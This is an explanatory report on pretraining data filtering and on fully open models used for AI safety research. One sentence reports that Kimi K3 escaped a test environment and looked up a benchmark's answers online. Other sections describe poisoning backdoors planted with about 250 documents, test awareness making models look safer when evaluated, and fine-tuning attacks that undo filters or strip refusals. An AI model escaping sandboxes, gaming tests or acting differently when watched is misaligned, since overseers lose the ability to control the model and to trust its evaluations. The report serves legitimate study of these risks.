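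Rathi and Radford (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They too filtered medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the largest ones to refuse medical questions. A model that has rarely seen medical terms can learn to refuse by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in toxic sentences also appear in the harmless text the model was trained on.

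Rathi and Radford's results also point to a possible problem with EleutherAI's method. When they hid individual medical words and phrases, the model learned to refuse medical questions at twice the unfiltered model's rate, without refusing other questions notably more often. When they removed whole documents, as EleutherAI did, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering by document may therefore make it harder to add sensible refusals afterwards. EleutherAI's models had no chat training, so its tests could not have revealed this problem.

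### Evidence from other model sizes

EleutherAI's models are small by current standards, and the baseline model was weak for its size. The 2026 scaling studies used even smaller models, so they can show a trend but not what happens in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Encouragingly, filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones on the filtered subjects as model size increases. Rathi and Radford found that their largest model trained on filtered documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. Hiding individual words raised that factor from about 30 to more than 7,000. The gap grew with model size under both methods. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reported the same pattern in models of up to 5 billion parameters. In the protein models, Maiwald and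 colleagues found that the gap grew because unfiltered models improved faster with size. Between the smallest and largest sizes, filtered models made only 36% of the unfiltered models' gain in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% of the gain for other proteins.

The studies disagree about whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models resist fine-tuning more strongly, and Maiwald's group found that recovery gets harder as size increases. But Glarou and Jaggi could undo plain filtering with 0.13 million tokens in their smallest model and 0.10 million in their largest. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. In their largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a method that removes knowledge after training.

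The amounts of fine-tuning in these experiments are so far apart that the measures need comparing too.

| Test | Largest filtered model | Sign that the filter had failed | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 6.9 billion parameters | Baseline's score on repaired WMDP-Bio tests | More than 305 million tokens of proxy papers |
| Rosati and colleagues | 6.9 billion (EleutherAI's Strong Filter) | 60% on WMDP-Bio | About 126 steps on WMDP-Bio at the largest step size |
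| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Unfiltered model's accuracy in predicting medical papers | 0.10 million tokens of medical papers |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Unfiltered model's accuracy in predicting viral proteins | $47–79 of computing |

The difference between 305 million tokens and 0.10 million probably comes largely from what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their layout and stock phrases, long before it knows enough medicine to answer questions. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Within 100 steps of fine-tuning on influenza sequences, Evo 2 became much better at predicting them, but its ability to predict a strain's virulence hardly changed. Glarou and Jaggi's figure is therefore weak evidence that an attacker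 could restore useful knowledge so quickly.

### What the questions leave out

WMDP-Bio tests whether a model knows certain facts. EleutherAI acknowledges that helping someone make a weapon might also require reading images, using software or working out why an experiment failed. A filtered model with a low score might therefore still be useful to an attacker in the laboratory, and a model that has regained its score through fine-tuning might be of no practical help. EleutherAI adds that its attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get out of the models.

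A more capable model might also work out what the filter removed, because much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon overlaps with the ordinary biology, chemistry and laboratory practice it has learned. A developer could rule this out only by removing subjects that legitimate users need.

The nearest evidence comes from biological models. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* describes a simple program, trained on only 37 examples, that used Evo 2's activations to predict the virulence of influenza strains. It did 77% better with Evo 2 than with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which suggests that Evo 2 learned something relevant from the remaining genomes. But Llama is a general language model, and without an unfiltered Evo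 2 for comparison, the result can't show how much the filter removed.

Maiwald and colleagues did have unfiltered models to compare with, and their results are mixed. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, so they didn't simply learn the missing ability from related data. But when the largest filtered model was trained to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, it also improved on viral ones. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model, although an unfiltered model with the same extra training stayed well ahead.

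Neither experiment fully tests the objection, because protein models can't reason through a problem in words and EleutherAI's filtered models can't follow instructions. A full test would require a matched pair of much stronger language models, one filtered and one not. EleutherAI lists larger and more capable filtered models among its priorities for future work.

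## Filtering in other laboratories and in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to train matched pairs of models far larger than EleutherAI's, but in August 2025 outsiders did not know whether either company had done so. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," Stella Biderman told Fortune. Both companies published seemingly conflicting results on filtering that month.

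### Anthropic's matched pairs

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Like EleutherAI, Anthropic trained matched models from scratch. EleutherAI had repeated examples to replace the text it filtered out, whereas Anthropic drew its filtered text from a larger pool, which gave both models the same number of examples without that repetition.

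They had no labelled documents for comparing possible filters, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions from a version of Claude that doesn't refuse, and the harmless ones were Claude's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The best filter on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, working from written instructions, with an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means that a filter catches every harmful document and flags no harmless ones. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on all the pretraining text.

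On real pretraining text the order was different. When Chen and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check after the small model, the language model trained on the result did slightly better on WMDP than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written. The small model worked better alone, and they chose it for the main result. At the strictness they settled on, filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they express this as a share of the unfiltered model's lead over chance:

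(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

General knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. The maths results were noisier.

This agrees with EleutherAI's finding, but the effect is smaller. EleutherAI's Weak Filter removed about half of its baseline's lead over chance. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had a score with little room to fall, since 33.7% is less than the 46% that EleutherAI got on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer. Chen and colleagues tried several levels of strictness and reported the one with a good balance of results, which may make the filter look slightly better than it is. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work. This matters less for Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, than it would for an open-model builder.

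### OpenAI's halved biology data

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. The company reused filters from its closed model GPT-4o to remove harmful CBRN text, and it cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) checked the effect in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that it would answer the biology questions.

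The researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but it scored about the same as the other model. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

The most likely reason is that halving the data is a weak treatment. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, about five hundred of them remain in the training data. Even EleutherAI's much stricter Strong Filter did not remove all of its model's lead on the multiple-choice questions.

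The comparison is also much less controlled than EleutherAI's or Anthropic's. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss and o4-mini as a matched pair, so some other advantage in one model's training could hide a loss of biological knowledge. The comparison may not even test the CBRN filter, because OpenAI had already built it for GPT-4o and may have used it on o4-mini too. If so, the only relevant difference between the two models is the halving.

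A third possibility, which would count against filtering, is that the models worked out some of what they were not taught. Both OpenAI models are good at reasoning and may be able to do this. Several of OpenAI's tests require a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure or explain why an experiment failed, while WMDP mostly tests recall. EleutherAI's models were too small to settle this objection. But because there are two simpler explanations, the OpenAI result is only weak evidence for this one, and it is more informative about weak filters than about filtering in general.

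Wallace and colleagues were somewhat reassured that halving the biology data made so little difference, because it suggested that an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology text might not gain much either. They didn't test this, and they list as a limitation that restoring the removed documents might raise the model's scores further.

### What Moonshot removed

In October 2026 Moonshot applied filtering to a product, Kimi K3.1 Pro, targeting hacking rather than biology. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with a great deal of extra training. Much of that was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, this training covered hundreds of kinds of work.

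The model's ability to break into software grew with the extra training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter by Maier (2026), gives the fullest account of Moonshot's response. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general midtraining text and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both for the open release but kept the general coding tasks. Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks.

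Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploit development, which means turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The test uses real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and Node.js, which runs code on many web servers. The usual defences stay on. For each task, the model gets the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives four scores.

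| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

### Reading the 9.5 points

The table is informative because its second row, like EleutherAI's unfiltered baseline, isolates the effect of removing the data. In this case, the other change was the extra training. Maier suggests that other developers, open and closed, could be asked for the same comparison.

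Filtering had a small effect. The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points without filtering, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The Reuters headline *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) is accurate only if the new model is compared with a version that Moonshot did not release.

Three attempts per task also make the score a poor guide to what a patient user could do. Suppose, for simplicity, that every task is equally hard and that a model has the same chance p of solving it on each try. The share it solves within three tries is:

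1 − (1 − p)³

A score of 90.5% then means p is about 54%, and a score of 81.0% means p is about 43%. With five tries instead of three, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model may fail some however often it tries, so the true benefit of retrying is smaller. But a person who runs the model on their own machines can retry many times, limited only by the cost of electricity.

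There is also a question of whether the 9.5 points are real. All four scores in the table are exactly what a test of 21 tasks would produce: 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved. A test of 42 or 63 tasks could produce them too, but it would be quite a coincidence for four scores on a much larger test all to fall on whole numbers of twenty-firsts. If there are 21 tasks, the filter cost the model two of them. With so few tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is larger than the difference itself:

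√(0.905 × 0.095 ÷ 21 + 0.810 × 0.190 ÷ 21) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

This formula somewhat overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two results as independent, although both versions faced the same tasks. Still, a difference of two tasks could easily be luck, and so could the released model's gap behind DeepSeek's, which would be a single task. The jump from Kimi K3's 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be luck. The test is therefore good evidence that the released model is far better at writing exploits than its predecessor, but rather weak evidence that the filter made it worse.

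### Why the skill survived

If the effect is real, its small size is unsurprising. EleutherAI's filter removed precise facts that few documents contain, and writing exploits depends less on such facts. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how data moves through memory, run the program, see what went wrong and try again. Programmers do most of this when they fix ordinary bugs, and Moonshot kept the coding tasks that teach it.

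OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss supports the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues trained that model on 264 public hacking challenges to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and its scores hardly changed. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising ideas too early, which have little to do with security. A model that improves in those respects will get better at hacking even without further training on hacking, and K3.1 Pro's extra training was largely practice at long tasks with tools. In a post on another method of restricting a model's knowledge, Anthropic says some abilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

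Moonshot's test also gives the model much of the information it needs by supplying the source code and the hint. EleutherAI's open-book test similarly supplied the abstract, and the filtered models did nearly as well on it as the baseline. Moonshot also began filtering late, starting K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, which had finished pretraining and could already solve a third of the tasks.

The filter does not seem to have reduced the model's general ability. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But the index doesn't include the unfiltered version, so it can't show how the filter affected performance. Scores for both versions on the same coding tests would answer that question.

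### The release rule and the case for defenders

Moonshot explained its decision by saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because closed models that have been public for at least three months are still better at hacking. Few open-model builders have stated a limit on what they will release, and Moonshot's is specific enough for others to check.

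The company also argues that open weights help defenders by letting more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Maier adds that Moonshot wants the ability to spread gradually. The argument is serious, but the filter works against it, because a defender looking for flaws needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker. The exploit test scores a model on completing an attack with a hint, so a defender cannot tell from the result how well the released model finds flaws unaided or fixes them.

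The rule sets a distance from the best closed models but no upper limit, a weakness that better testing would not remove. As those models improve, the rule permits more dangerous open weights, which lack a closed service's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues justified releasing gpt-oss in 2025 partly by comparing it with models already available, but they also warned that a series of releases could carry open models to a dangerous level in small steps, with no single release looking like the cause.

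UK AISI's test of the new model supports both Moonshot's claim and the worry about it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which the institute published in December, reports results on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack in many steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, and neither model completed the hardest range. On this evidence Moonshot kept to its rule, since it released the weights in November, about five months after a closed model of similar ability came out. But UK AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. The comparison cannot show whether the filter helped, because that would require testing the version Moonshot did not release.

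### Moonshot's design beside EleutherAI's

| | EleutherAI and UK AISI | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Proxy knowledge about biological threats | Computer security |
| Stage of training | Pretraining and annealing | Midtraining and reinforcement learning |
| Size of model | 6.9 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Main test | Public questions with published repairs | Unpublished exploit tasks |
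| Score without and with filtering | 43.0% and 34.0% (Weak Filter, multiple choice) | 90.5% and 81.0% |
| Fine-tuning attack | Up to 305 million tokens | None reported |
| What outsiders can get | Both versions of the model, the code and most of the data | The filtered model |

The two filters lowered scores by almost the same number of points, but from very different starting scores. EleutherAI's filtered model scored 9 points above chance. A model cannot produce a working exploit by guessing, so nearly all of K3.1 Pro's 81% reflects actual ability.

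The subject and the late start of filtering explain Moonshot's weaker result better than model size does. Rathi and Radford found that filtering limits larger models more, and K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as EleutherAI's models, so its size should, if anything, have made filtering more effective. But their trend comes from models that had never seen the filtered text in bulk, so it may not apply to one that had already been through pretraining.

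The missing fine-tuning test is the most important gap for an open-weight model. OpenAI had set a precedent with gpt-oss by trying to make the model as dangerous as possible before release, assuming that an attacker might spend millions of dollars on computing. Baptista, Constantin and Maier describe nothing similar from Moonshot. K3.1 Pro's size offers some protection. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, so fine-tuning the model takes a cluster of expensive processors. That rules out most hobbyists but not a well-funded criminal group or a government.

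EleutherAI expected a shortage of good data to slow attackers down more than the price of computing would, but that is unlikely to hold for hacking. Security researchers publish their techniques so that others can defend against them, and OpenAI found so many solutions to its 264 challenges online that during training it had to block the websites carrying them. An attacker would therefore have plenty of data for restoring what Moonshot removed. The gain would probably be modest, though, if fine-tuning only brings the model back to the level of the unfiltered version, since most of the risk is in the 81% that needs no tampering.

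There is no good evidence that Moonshot got the idea for K3.1 Pro's filtering from EleutherAI. None of the three accounts of Moonshot's decision mentions EleutherAI, UK AISI or CAISI. Filtering was already publicly known, since OpenAI had used it on two models and Anthropic had published a study of it. Moonshot also had other reasons to be careful. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Baptista reports that a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. That draft probably came too late to affect the training, but Moonshot may have expected it.

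## Fully open models as testbeds for safety research

Most open-weight builders, including Moonshot, publish only finished models, so outsiders can measure a model's behaviour but can't vary how its maker trained it. Fully open models remove that limit, and researchers at UK AISI have used them to study where a model's behaviour comes from.

### What weights can't show

Plenty of safety research needs only a model's weights. With them, a researcher can fine-tune away the model's refusals or change its activations and observe the effect. In 2026, UK AISI's Model Transparency team, which works on ways models might undermine safety tests, altered the activations of Z.ai's GLM-5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. The experiment used a scenario in which a model has the chance to blackmail someone, and it required no training data.

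The team couldn't tell from the weights where GLM-5 had learned to look out for tests. A series of checkpoints would show when the habit appeared, and the training data would show which text the model was training on at the time. To establish the cause, though, researchers would have to change the data and retrain the model with the same code and settings. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that outsiders need all of this to assess claims about a model's safety. Ai2 has an interest in the argument, since full openness sets its models apart from stronger Chinese ones, but it is right about questions of cause.

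If a model often chooses to deceive its developers when told it is an AI assistant, one possible reason is that the web contains a lot of fiction and articles about AI systems that do this. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by removing such documents from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the results.

To find the documents, they searched the training text for general discussion of AI and for sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The search flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the annealing data. They deleted the flagged documents and repeated some of the others so that the filtered model would still train on 550 billion tokens. Retraining took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. For the comparison, they wrote 4,174 questions, each with a situation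 and two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own.

On the questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Someone with only the unfiltered model's weights could have measured the 45%, but not how much of it came from text about AI.

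### What each suite allows

Researchers often work with a suite, a family of models that a builder trains in the same way except for one or two differences. Those differences determine which questions researchers can use the suite to answer.

The models in EleutherAI's Pythia suite, released in 2023, differ mainly in size. Pythia also includes optimizer states, the running averages that a training program keeps for each weight and uses to decide how far to adjust it. With these, a researcher can restart training partway through and closely reproduce the original run. But Pythia is now dated. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Pythia is therefore poorly suited to research on reasoning or long tasks.

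OLMo 3, the current version of Ai2's flagship, is more useful for comparing stages of training. Ai2 released it in November 2025 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, with data and checkpoints from each stage. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), also describes smaller samples of the data, 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for annealing, which Ai2 publishes for groups that can't afford a full run. In December 2025 Ai2 released OLMo 3.1, which includes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model made by giving the earlier one 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors, so any difference between the two must come from the extra training.

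Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern successor to Pythia. It has five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints. Training the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors, so a university group could change its training data and retrain it many times.

The Deep Ignorance suite, from the filtering project, was built for questions about training data. EleutherAI lists 18 models, one trained on unfiltered data and 17 with filters or other safeguards. Each pretraining-stage model has 101 checkpoints and each annealing-stage model has 11, except those with circuit breaking. Four of the models combine a stricter or looser filter in pretraining with a stricter or looser one in annealing. These four score between 34.0% and 36.8% on the repaired multiple-choice test of biological knowledge, so no combination clearly stands out.

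The suite can also help show when a model learned something. At the end of pretraining, the unfiltered model scored 38.3% on the multiple-choice test and 36.1% on the cloze version, which doesn't show the options together. Annealing raised the multiple-choice score to 43.0% but left the cloze score almost unchanged, at 36.3%. The annealing data contained both many scientific papers and questions with answers. Because only one format improved, the gain looks more like practice at taking tests than knowledge gained from the papers.

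### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

The best-known study to involve both institute researchers and an open builder's models is about sabotaging models through their training data. AI companies train on text from the public web, where an attacker could post documents that teach a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and the number would rise as training sets grew.

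Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this assumption was wrong for the backdoors they tested. The team came mainly from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In the main experiment, they trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A backdoored model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

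With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned share was tiny:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

This headline result didn't come from an open builder's models. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, ran the experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of UK AISI did most of the follow-up work, which included experiments on Pythia. She wanted to vary how the poison was spread through the data, but a full training run for each variation would have been too expensive. Instead, she restarted Pythia 6.9B from a checkpoint halfway through its training and continued for a few hundred steps with different mixtures of clean and poisoned text.

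In this experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on. When training continued on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. Restarting training required Pythia's code, checkpoints and optimizer states, so a model released only as finished weights would not have worked.

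EleutherAI did a little more than supply the model. Souly and colleagues thank Hailey Schoelkopf, one of Pythia's creators, for her help with the suite, but nobody from EleutherAI is an author. The Pythia runs used a cluster at the University of Birmingham, and the project also used Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that UK AISI's parent department funds.

The team used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo for a third set of experiments, on poisoned fine-tuning data. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the team increased the clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000. These experiments didn't need a fully open model, because the team supplied all the fine-tuning data.

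The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial chatbot, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later safety training. Making a model write gibberish or German may also take fewer examples than making it do something complicated and harmful.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues also tried adding text about AI to the training data. They had language models write millions of documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, in which an AI system faces a choice like those in their questions. The system chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other. They trained one new model with each set, which made up about 1% of the model's training tokens. The rest was unfiltered text.

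They wrote no such documents for the questions based on textbooks, so those questions show whether the effect carries over to situations the new documents didn't describe.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

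The benefit of the good examples carried over to the textbook questions, but the harm from the bad ones did not. Random guessing would give 50%, so even the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour showed no real preference for such behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both groups of questions, and their shared style may have made it easier for the models to apply what they learned from one group to the other.

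To see whether the effects lasted, Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same chat and preference training, using data that Ai2 had published for OLMo 3. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. After this training, the model with the bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, contrary to what a simple theory of self-fulfilling stories would predict. The effects may have lasted partly because OLMo 3's safety data mostly covers people misusing a model, and so did little to correct deception or power-seeking by the model itself.

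The good examples worked almost as well when they were added only at the end of training. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of training, about a tenth as many as in the full version. After chat training, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the full version. A developer can therefore try adding good examples to an existing open-weight model, whereas testing the effect of removing documents requires the original data. Average scores on general tests fell by two to four points, depending on the version.

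UK AISI's role was small. One of the six authors, David Demitri Africa, works there, and most of the others were at Geodesic Research, a Cambridge group that Kyle O'Brien joined after the filtering project. The group ran its experiments on Isambard. EleutherAI and Ai2 supplied essential components, though neither took part as an organisation. The unfiltered model started from a Deep Ignorance checkpoint, which avoided a full pretraining run, and Tice and colleagues say open-source work spared them from writing training software or collecting a web dataset.

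### Tracing test awareness through OLMo 3

UK AISI and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that the reasoning of newer open-weight models more often mentions that they may be taking a test. Roughly 3–6% of responses included such a mention, and in those responses models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in others. A model may therefore look safer in a safety test than it would be in ordinary use. The rate of these mentions nearly doubled between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, which differ only in how long they were trained with reinforcement learning.

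In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used the model's checkpoints to find when evaluation awareness appeared. Robert Kirk had worked on both the filtering and poisoning studies at UK AISI. The researchers ran 444 harmful or manipulative prompts eight times each on every checkpoint and used another language model to flag any reasoning that mentioned a possible test.

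At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the model's reasoning did so. The rate jumped when Ai2 fine-tuned the model on example responses, then fell sharply after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. It rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average.

Because Ai2 publishes OLMo 3's training data, Bharadwaj and Kirk could look for the source of the model's habit of mentioning possible tests. They compared responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the fine-tuning and preference data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the fine-tuning responses, and 21% of them mentioned a possible test. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the responses in the preference data, where 8% of the preferred responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones mentioned a test. OLMo 3 probably learned much of the habit from DeepSeek-R1's responses.

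The evidence is weaker than that from Tice's experiment, because Bharadwaj and Kirk found the suspect examples but didn't retrain the model without them. They could say even less about reinforcement learning, because the relevant text is what the model writes during training, and Ai2 had not released it. Ai2 supplied the models and data but took no part in the study.

Another comparison of OLMo 3 checkpoints shows that researchers can find when a behaviour changed without learning why. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the share of unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter models on two prompt sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

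| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Chat model after fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final chat model | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning model after fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The final chat model was less safe than an earlier version, and preference training raised the rate of unsafe answers in both branches. The reasoning model did worse than the chat model, but this doesn't prove that reasoning makes a model less safe, because Ai2 trained the two on different data.

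Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of a similar decline in safety during preference training to particular pairs in OLMo 3's preference data. In these pairs, the preferred response encouraged the model to go along with a harmful request, and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire then changed the data to see whether it could reduce the problem without losing the general improvements. Its method also found behaviour that few people would think to test for, such as a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 provided the models, data and test software, and its account doesn't mention any government institute.

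### Whether findings carry over to larger models

The main doubt about this research is whether small open models behave like the ones that worry the institutes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 90 times as many parameters as the largest OLMo 3 model, and Pythia and Deep Ignorance are smaller still. Leading companies also use much more reinforcement learning. Some dangerous behaviour may not exist in a model that can't plan or use tools. Tice and colleagues accept that their models are too weak for realistic tests of such behaviour, so they measured which action a model would choose, not whether it could carry it out.

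The evidence that findings carry over to other models is strongest for the poisoning result, because Souly and colleagues tested it across a twentyfold range of sizes and found much the same pattern in Pythia, Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The result also supports replacing full training runs with restarted checkpoints, which take less compute, although the Pythia tests used a different backdoor. However, the size range stops at 13 billion parameters, far below the largest current models.

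The strength of other findings depends on model size. A probe is a simple program that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that, with a million labelled examples, the probe's error rate fell from 28.6% early in the pretraining of the smaller OLMo 3 model to 11.1% in the released version, before any chat training. For the larger model, it fell from 17.7% to 7.2%. A researcher who tested probes only on a small or half-trained model would underestimate how well they work. The effect of data filtering also grew with model size.

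Ai2 offers some evidence that results from small models can predict those of larger ones. A trend line through the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the fifth's average score on standard tests to within 0.3 points. But the fifth is only about twice the size of the fourth, and an average over many tests of maths, coding and reading is likely to change more smoothly with size than a tendency to deceive. Nobody has yet drawn such a line for the effect of stories about AI. Tice and colleagues cite earlier evidence that what models learn in pretraining persists more strongly in larger ones, which would increase the stories' effect, but they leave the question open.

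Bharadwaj and Kirk say it is unclear whether their results apply to frontier models, partly because Ai2 trains OLMo so differently. In their data, the habit of mentioning tests was already common in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so it isn't limited to small models. But a company that writes its own training examples wouldn't copy the habit from DeepSeek. The rise during reinforcement learning is more likely to occur elsewhere, since other companies use that method heavily, and it is also the result Bharadwaj and Kirk could explain least.

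For now, an institute that wants to study test awareness has to choose between a strong model such as GLM-5, whose training data is secret, and a weaker one such as OLMo 3, whose data is public. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. That design makes larger models cheaper to train and run, but someone would still have to pay for the computing power.

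## Shared test software and a shared list of open problems

Ai2 and EleutherAI give away software as well as models. UK AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses for many of its own tests, and its researchers have helped write a public list of unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. The software and the list can reach far more people than joint research does, but neither obliges anyone to do anything.

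### How Inspect assembles a test

UK AISI released Inspect under an open-source licence on 10 May 2024. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that open builders had inspired Inspect, and named Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia and GPT-NeoX. He described the release as "our effort to contribute back".

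The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation describes a test as a "task" with three parts. The dataset holds the prompts, each with a correct answer or instructions for marking. The solver produces an answer to each prompt, and the scorer marks it.

For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the solver sends each question to the model under test and collects the reply. A correct reply may use different words from the answer on file, so the scorer uses a language model to compare the two. By default, the model under test marks its own replies, so a tester who wants an independent marker has to specify another model.

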